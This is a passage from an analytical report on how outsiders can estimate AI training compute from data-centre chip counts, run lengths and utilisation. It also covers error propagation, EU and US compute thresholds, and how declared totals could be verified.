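| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 92 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 days |

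Some of these are estimates, and GPT-4's 95 days is the middle of the range SemiAnalysis reported. Still, the list supports 100 days as a default for a large pretraining run. Some runs take longer, such as the 180-day run for Falcon-180B, a smaller model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

Training runs have become much longer since 2020. GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020, and Google's PaLM took 64 days in 2022. Across 38 of the largest language models since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 1.5. If run length had grown at that rate after GPT-4, Grok 3 would have taken about 180 days, but it took half as long. The six models above show no growth in run length over two years, so extrapolations from the trend are somewhat suspect.

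Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* explains why there should be a limit. A developer with a fixed deadline can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and methods. Suppose progress multiplies the value of each day of training by e^g every year. A run that lasts L years and keeps the chips and methods it started with then achieves an amount proportional to

**L × e^(−gL)**,

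which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's median estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips give 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Together that is a factor of 4.05, so g is 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval is 6 to 14 months. If the 1.4-fold trend held, runs would reach the limit around May 2027.

Developers don't seem to plan this way. In a forum analysis of 95 runs, the chips were two and a half years old on average, and longer runs didn't use worse hardware than shorter ones from the same year. Avoiding a late release probably matters more to developers. Nine months is therefore better used as an upper limit than as a forecast of the next run's length.

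For 100,000 H100s at 35% of the BF16 peak, duration and run share give the following totals.

| Length of run | All chips | Half the chips | A fifth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 days | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 150 days | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.9 × 10²⁶ |

The durations differ by a factor of 2.5 and the run shares by a factor of five. Both can also change during a run, since Epoch AI believes developers can add new chips partway through with some engineering effort.

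### One run on several sites

The formula also assumes that the run stays inside the facility, which may not be true of GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the compute it needed "was not available as part of one cluster" and that OpenAI had to train across several. OpenAI also says it trained the model on Microsoft's Azure "supercomputers", in the plural. Tootoonchian didn't say how far apart the clusters were. If some were outside Goodyear, Epoch AI's chip count may be too low.

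Google did this earlier with Gemini Ultra. *Gemini* (2023) reports training the model on groups of TPUs in multiple data centres. As in Meta's Llama run, each group worked on its own copy of the model and had to combine results with the others only once per step. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar arrangement with several pods of 8,960 chips each.

Distance between sites slows training less than one might expect. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) calculate in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that a signal takes 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and back through optical fibre. That is less than 1% of the six-second step in Llama 3.1's training, although a real exchange between sites takes several trips and a lot of bandwidth. The sites can also differ in size, because a smaller one can process a smaller part of each batch.

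The Gemini 2.5 run also spent most of its time on useful work. Hardware failures interrupted it several times an hour, but each interruption lasted only tens of seconds, and the software then kept training without the affected chips at about 97% of full speed. The chips were computing for 93.4% of the run. About 4.5% of the steps were repeated or later undone, which leaves 89% of the time for useful work, close to Meta's figure for a run in one place. Google doesn't report MFU, so the time lost to slower communication within each step is unknown.

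An estimate for one building or campus can therefore be far below the compute used to train a model. Patel and colleagues described Omaha as one of three Google sites about 15 miles apart, with a fourth 50 miles away in Lincoln. They expected the four to form a single training cluster by 2026. If Google did link them, the chips in Omaha would be only part of what one run could use.

### One site with several users

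xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 at Colossus 1. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site from SpaceX, xAI's owner. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* quotes Anthropic as saying that the site's more than 220,000 GPUs would improve capacity for Claude's paying subscribers. That use is inference, which is also how Tom's Hardware describes it.

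Epoch AI puts the site at about 300,000 H100e, enough for 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation. A run of that size would be the largest known by a wide margin, but the site's actual training compute may be close to zero. The building and cooling equipment would look the same in a satellite picture in both cases.

*Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the Anthropic deal covers about 325,000 GPUs across the Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 more for $920 million a month. Digital Citizen's *SpaceX signs massive Google compute deal* places Google's chips in Colossus 1, which seems to conflict with Anthropic having all of that site. Google is also paying more than twice as much per GPU, which suggests its chips are newer and therefore more likely to be in Colossus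 2.

Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so a site's user can change in about the time one large training run takes. An estimate that names the developer therefore needs a date, just as a chip count does.

Sites that a developer's parent company owns and uses have the same problem. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Gemini. According to third-party estimates for mid-2025, about half of Meta's compute went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. An analyst can infer little about training from a chip count at a Google or Meta site without knowing which part of the company uses the chips.

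### When a facility figure is a ceiling

An outsider who knows only a site's chips and dates can calculate a ceiling on what the site contributed to a run. The ceiling should use the most favourable plausible inputs. For 100,000 H100s in BF16, 45% utilisation and 150 days give 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost twice the central figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for 35% utilisation and 100 days. The central figure is what the site would deliver if a developer used all of it in an ordinary way, and is neither a ceiling nor an estimate of a real run.

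A facility's capacity figure becomes an estimate of training compute once there is evidence that one developer trained one model there, along with the approximate number of chips and the dates of the run. Grok 3 comes close, since xAI gave the size of the cluster, reports gave the GPU-hours, and Musk announced the end of pretraining. For Colossus 1 under Anthropic, the chip count and user are well documented, but the evidence suggests the chips are used for inference, so even a good capacity figure is almost no help in estimating training compute.

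If the developer can link sites, the upper limit on a model's training compute has to include all of them. OpenAI's 1,743,000 H100e could deliver about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. A run using the same share of the fleet as GPT-4.5 would get 1 to 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and one using GPT-5's share would get less than 0.9 × 10²⁷, possibly much less.

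## How large the combined error is, and when it matters

An estimate of a facility's training compute is a product of several uncertain numbers. An outsider who knows which cluster a developer used, but not for how long or how efficiently, can estimate a run's compute to within a factor of about two. For a site known only from satellite pictures, the factor is more than three. Either estimate can be accurate enough to show which side of a legal threshold a run is on if the run is far from the threshold, but neither is as accurate as European regulators ask developers to be.

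### How errors combine when factors multiply

An error factor f means the true value has a 90% chance of lying between the estimate divided by f and the estimate times f. An estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with an error factor of two therefore covers 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Suppose that an analyst's estimate of a run's duration has an error factor of 1.6 and the estimate of its utilisation has one of 1.4. If both were too low by that much, the product would be too low by a factor of 2.2. But each has only a 5% chance of being at least that far too low, so if the errors are independent, both will be only about once in 400 cases. Usually they partly cancel. The formula for combining them is:

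**total error factor = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …))**

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Here the errors are ln 1.6 ≈ 0.47 and ln 1.4 ≈ 0.34, which combine to 0.58, or a factor of exp(0.58) ≈ 1.8.

The formula assumes that each error is log-normal, so an estimate is as likely to be twice the true value as half of it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) used simulation instead, with log-normal distributions for most inputs and a normal distribution for utilisation. It estimated the number of chip-hours in a training run, an input to its cost estimates, to within a factor of three.

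Squaring the errors gives the largest one most of the weight, so an analyst who wants a better estimate should first work on the input with the largest error, even if another would be easier to improve.

### Three states of knowledge

The next table combines the errors for three levels of disclosure. The factors are assumptions, chosen to fit the evidence on each input.

| Input | Only utilisation unknown | Disclosed cluster | Site seen from satellites |
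|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | Known | Known | 1.54 |
| Chip type | Known | Known | 1.4 |
| Duration | Known | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Utilisation | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Run share | Known | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| **Combined error factor** | **1.3** | **2.0** | **3.4** |

In the first column, utilisation ranges from 30% to 50%, a factor of 1.3 either side of the geometric mean of 39%. In the other two columns, it ranges from 25% to 49%, a factor of 1.4 either side of 35%. Duration ranges from about 60 to 160 days, a factor of 1.6 either side of 100 days. The IT power factor comes from Epoch AI's claim that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4, which becomes 1.54 at 90%. The chip type factor roughly covers a site that could hold either H100s or the newer chips at Abilene. Run share ranges from 50% to 98% for the disclosed cluster, centred on 70%, and from 16% to 100% for the satellite site, centred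 on 40%.

For a disclosed cluster, duration accounts for half of the combined uncertainty (measured by the squared logarithms of the error factors), and utilisation and run share account for a quarter each. Learning the exact dates of the run would reduce the error factor from 2.0 to 1.6. For the satellite site, run share alone accounts for 57%. Measuring the site's power perfectly would reduce the error factor only from 3.4 to 3.1, while knowing the run share would reduce it to 2.2. More detailed satellite images would therefore improve the estimate little unless they also helped show what the chips are doing.

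These shares depend on the assumed factors. For example, *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training AI models, attributes 66% of the uncertainty in its emissions estimates to training FLOP, 27% to hardware and 7% to the electricity grid. This breakdown mostly repeats the study's assumed errors of 30%, 20% and 10% for these inputs, which give shares of 64%, 29% and 7% when each is squared and divided by the total of the squares.

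The following ranges are for a 100-day run in each of the three states, assuming 100,000 H100s or, for the satellite site, 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| State of knowledge | Central estimate (FLOP) | 90% range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Only utilisation unknown, all chips in the run | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 to 4.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Disclosed cluster, run share about 70% | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 to 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Site seen from satellites, run share about 40% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.35 to 4.0 × 10²⁶ |

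Poorer information mainly lowers the bottom of the range and leaves the top almost unchanged, because a developer can always use fewer chips than the facility has but not more.

Even the first row may understate the error for new hardware. Beam's utilisation over its whole run was 13%, far below the assumed 30%. Erben and colleagues give a utilisation range of 20% to 60% for language models, which makes the error factor 1.7.

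### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats errors as independent, but estimates for several sites often rely on the same reference run. If an analyst applies Llama 3.1's 35% utilisation to 100 sites and the true average is 25%, all 100 estimates are too high by a factor of 1.4. Errors in power or run share tend to average out across many sites, but this shared error does not. With 100 equal satellite sites and fully independent errors, the total would have an error factor of only about 1.15. If the sites share one utilisation figure with an error factor of 1.4, that rises to about 1.4.

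A shared error matters less when comparing sites. If two sites have similar chips and the analyst's utilisation figure is wrong by the same factor for both, the error cancels out in the ratio of their estimated compute. Outsiders can therefore rank sites by compute more reliably than they can estimate the sites' combined total.

Mistakes about number formats don't fit the formula either, because they shift the whole estimate. For example, if only utilisation is unknown and the correct range for a BF16 run is 2.6 to 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an analyst who multiplies the same utilisation by the FP8 peak gets 5.1 to 8.5 × 10²⁶, which doesn't overlap the correct range. Widening the error factor to cover both ranges would put the most likely value between them, which neither format would produce. It is better to give a separate estimate for each format.

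Number formats are hard to match across a large dataset. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compares clusters with the largest training runs by using each cluster's highest speed in any 32-, 16- or 8-bit format, because its source for the runs did not record their formats. That is reasonable for a chart covering many years, but a reader who takes one cluster's speed from it may be using a peak that was not available in the format the run used.

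A third problem is treating a ceiling as a central estimate. With favourable inputs, 100,000 H100s could deliver 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 150 days of BF16 training. Applying an error factor of 3.4 to that figure would extend the range to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than the chips could deliver in that time at their full BF16 peak. The ceiling already assumes favourable inputs, so only the part of the range below it makes sense.

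The ranges above also assume that a large training run took place at the site. A data centre that only serves users has a training total of zero, but dividing an estimate by an error factor, whether 3.4 or 31, always gives a positive number. An analyst should therefore state separately how likely it is that such a run took place.

### Are Epoch AI's confidence grades wide enough?

Epoch AI grades the estimates in its database of AI models as Confident, Likely or Speculative, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 and 31 in either direction. An estimate is Confident if the developer reported everything needed or if only utilisation is missing and falls within the typical 30–50%. An estimate with further gaps is Likely. For example, MedBERT's developers trained it for a week on one V100 but didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's matrix units, which could change the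 total fourfold. Speculative estimates depend almost entirely on plausible ranges for things like training time and hardware.

For the first state of knowledge, a factor of three is generous compared with the formula's 1.3, but it allows for unusual runs like Beam and for mistakes in the reported figures. The satellite site would probably be Speculative, which gives a factor of 31 compared with the formula's 3.4. That seems much too wide on the upper side. Multiplying the central estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁶ by 31 gives 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s more than a year at their full BF16 peak.

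Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, but its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP labels GPT-4 "low-precision", apparently a newer name for the middle grade. The interval that Epoch AI has published specifically for GPT-4 is much narrower than the range for either grade, corresponding to an error factor of 2.3.

GPT-4.5 shows why the middle grade is useful. The same list puts its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a low-precision estimate that Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's later work on OpenAI's spending implies 185 million H100-hours, which at 35% of the BF16 peak comes to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 3.6 times the benchmark figure. The two estimates therefore differ by more than a factor of three but well under a factor of ten.

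Researchers were more optimistic in 2022, when *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* compared the results of different methods and concluded that most compute estimates were probably accurate within a factor of about two. This comparison requires enough published detail to use more than one method, so it provides little evidence about models whose developers publish almost nothing.

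A factor of three or four is a reasonable error for an outside estimate of a large run that certainly took place. If the analyst is less sure how the developer used the site, the lower bound should be a tenth of the estimate, and the upper bound can be the most compute the hardware could deliver.

### Gemini 1.0 Ultra as a test

Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, is a good test because outsiders estimated its compute from several kinds of evidence. *Gemini* reports that Google trained the model on TPU v4 chips in pods of 4,096 and kept a few 64-chip blocks in each pod as spares. Google did not publish the length of the run or the number of pods, parameters or training tokens.

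Epoch AI made its hardware estimate in a notebook that combines text and code. According to a forum analyst who went through it, the notebook cites SemiAnalysis's suggestion of 14 pods, or 57,344 chips, and The Information's report of 77,000 chips. Epoch AI assumed an MFU of 40% to 60%. The notebook's text gave a duration of three to six months, but its code used one to six months.

That discrepancy affects the result more than the disputed chip count does. A TPU v4 peaks at 275 trillion FLOP/s in BF16. If we take the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, 66,000 chips at 49% utilisation deliver 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month.

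| Duration range | Midpoint | Resulting estimate (FLOP) | Error factor if the ranges are 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 months | 2.4 months | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |
| 3 to 6 months | 4.2 months | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 |

These come close to the results in the forum discussion, which were 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the notebook as written and 1 × 10²⁶ with the longer duration. The longer duration raises the estimate by a factor of 1.7, while the choice between the two chip counts changes it by a factor of 1.3. The analyst also thought 40% to 60% was too high for MFU, and settled on 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

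Epoch AI then combined the hardware evidence with benchmark scores. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini Ultra, below both hardware results, so the benchmarks presumably implied a smaller run. Benchmarks alone are weak evidence, because when Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure.

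Other estimates were higher. Epoch AI's own figure was reportedly 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2024. In 2023, before the release, SemiAnalysis predicted that Google would exceed GPT-4's pre-training compute fivefold by the end of the year, which would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP based on SemiAnalysis's figure for GPT-4.

The estimates therefore run from 5 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶, a narrower spread than Epoch AI's middle grade would allow. Most of them draw on the same few reports about Google's chips, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate. All of them are at least five times the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the dispute doesn't affect whether that threshold was crossed. They fall on both sides of 10²⁶ FLOP, so they don't settle whether a threshold at that level was crossed.

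### The European Commission's 30%

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out two weeks before those obligations took effect on 2 August 2025. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute must notify the Commission within two weeks of doing so, or of learning that it will. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins and to track it afterwards. They must report the figure to two significant digits and explain how they reached it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

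Under the guidelines, developers may use any method as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, within 30% of the reported figure. In the hardware formula, they use a weighted average of peak performance if a cluster contains several chip types. If the number of chips changes during the run, they calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results.

A developer can usually meet this standard because it knows the model's size and the number of training tokens, and can count the operations. In *EngGPT2*, the developers used the hardware method, measuring utilisation separately for each stage of training and adding up the results. The operation count is 21% below their total, which is fairly loose agreement but still within the Commission's margin.

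Insiders can still misestimate compute if they use a careless utilisation figure. Multiplying all of Beam's GPU-hours by its steady MFU of 21% gives 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the operation count is 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is 40% lower. A developer that reported the first number would fall outside the Commission's margin, though it could easily avoid this by counting operations.

An outside estimate and a developer's report can also differ when both are correct, because they may define training compute differently. For the legal total, the Commission includes the computation a developer uses to generate private synthetic data for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Developers don't have to count failed experiments, safety tests, separate reward models or the training of a larger model used as a teacher. Epoch AI records fine-tuning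 separately from its main training compute figure, so its figure is particularly likely to differ from the developer's for models with a lot of reinforcement learning.

The next table applies the Commission's margin to the three states of knowledge, assuming log-normal errors. The last column lists the estimates that are too close to 10²⁵ FLOP to say with 95% confidence whether a model is above or below that threshold.

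| State of knowledge | Error factor | Chance of being within 30% | Estimates that leave the 10²⁵ line in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only utilisation unknown | 1.3 | 94% | 0.8 to 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Disclosed cluster | 2.0 | 55% | 0.5 to 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Site seen from satellites | 3.4 | 32% | 0.3 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ |

An outsider who knows everything except utilisation will probably estimate training compute within the standard's margin, but developers of the largest models seldom disclose that much. When the site is known only from satellite images, the estimate will fall outside that margin about two times in three.

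The combined error matters less for the largest clusters. At 35% utilisation in BF16, 100,000 H100s reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in just over three days, so almost any serious training run on such a cluster exceeds it. Under the satellite assumptions (a 100-day run on about 40% of the chips), it is unclear whether runs at sites with roughly 2,500 to 28,000 H100s exceed the threshold. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below but could not confidently rule out.

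A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP moves the doubtful range to between 25,000 and 280,000 H100s, and a cluster of 100,000 is well inside it. Someone who knows the dates and the run share can often tell whether such a site passed the threshold, but someone with only a satellite picture can't.

### American thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. It also required owners to report the location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data centre with fast networking and a "theoretical maximum" capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

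The order did not name a number format, and 100,000 H100s fall on different sides of the cluster threshold depending on which one applies.

| Peak used | Speed of 100,000 H100s (operations per second) | H100s needed to reach 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.99 × 10²⁰ | 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10²⁰ | 51,000 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10²⁰ | 25,000 |

The words "theoretical maximum" and the mention of integer operations support using the 8-bit peak. The phrase "for training AI" is a reason to leave out sparsity, which doesn't help with ordinary training. But a company with exactly 100,000 H100s could have used the BF16 peak to argue that its cluster was 1% too small to report. That argument is harder to make for newer sites, since a single building at Abilene exceeds 10²⁰ operations per second even in BF16.

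President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework for export controls also set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning.

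The federal government now takes a different approach under a June 2026 executive order, which sets up voluntary oversight of what it calls covered frontier models. Defense One (2026) reports that the National Security Agency will determine which systems meet the threshold, after other agencies establish a classified evaluation process. A good outside estimate of training compute may not help much in predicting the agency's decision.

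As training runs grow, more models will come close to any fixed compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects more than 200 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. This would keep the number of new models covered fairly stable, at a median of 14 to 16 a year, but an outsider would have to estimate the compute of both the model's run and the largest run. If each estimate has an independent error factor of 2.0, their ratio has an error factor of about 2.6.

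Proposals for international agreements also include speed limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals, four of which specify thresholds. One would prohibit clusters above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and another would prohibit those above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If such a treaty didn't specify a number format, it would have the same twofold ambiguity as the 2023 order. A third proposal would start regulating at 16 H100s, which avoids the ambiguity for H100s but requires a conversion for every other chip.

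### Checking a declared total

Existing rules rely on developers to report their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no regime with an independent technical way to verify the reported totals or detect undeclared runs. An outside estimate can expose a false report only if the two differ by more than the estimate's error. If the estimate for a disclosed cluster has an error factor of 2.0, a developer could understate its compute by a third without the estimate clearly showing it.

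Inspectors with access to the chips could estimate compute more accurately, though differing definitions of training compute would still produce discrepancies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of recomputation. The Commission's rules let developers exclude recomputation, so both numbers could be correct. An inspector who compared them directly would find a 50% discrepancy.

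The same work describes compute accounting, in which an operator declares everything its chips have done and inspectors check that too little capacity is left over for a secret training run. This requires much more accuracy than deciding whether one large model is above a threshold. At 35% utilisation in BF16, 100,000 H100s deliver 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so a 10% error in the accounts is enough to hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

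Inspectors would also have to know how efficiently the chips could run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests estimating this from similar workloads and theoretical models, but warns that significant error bars may remain. An operator that secretly raised its utilisation from 35% to 40% would gain about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year on the same cluster. As a safeguard, the paper proposes also monitoring the physical signatures of the chips' activity, since a software change that improves utilisation might alter them too.
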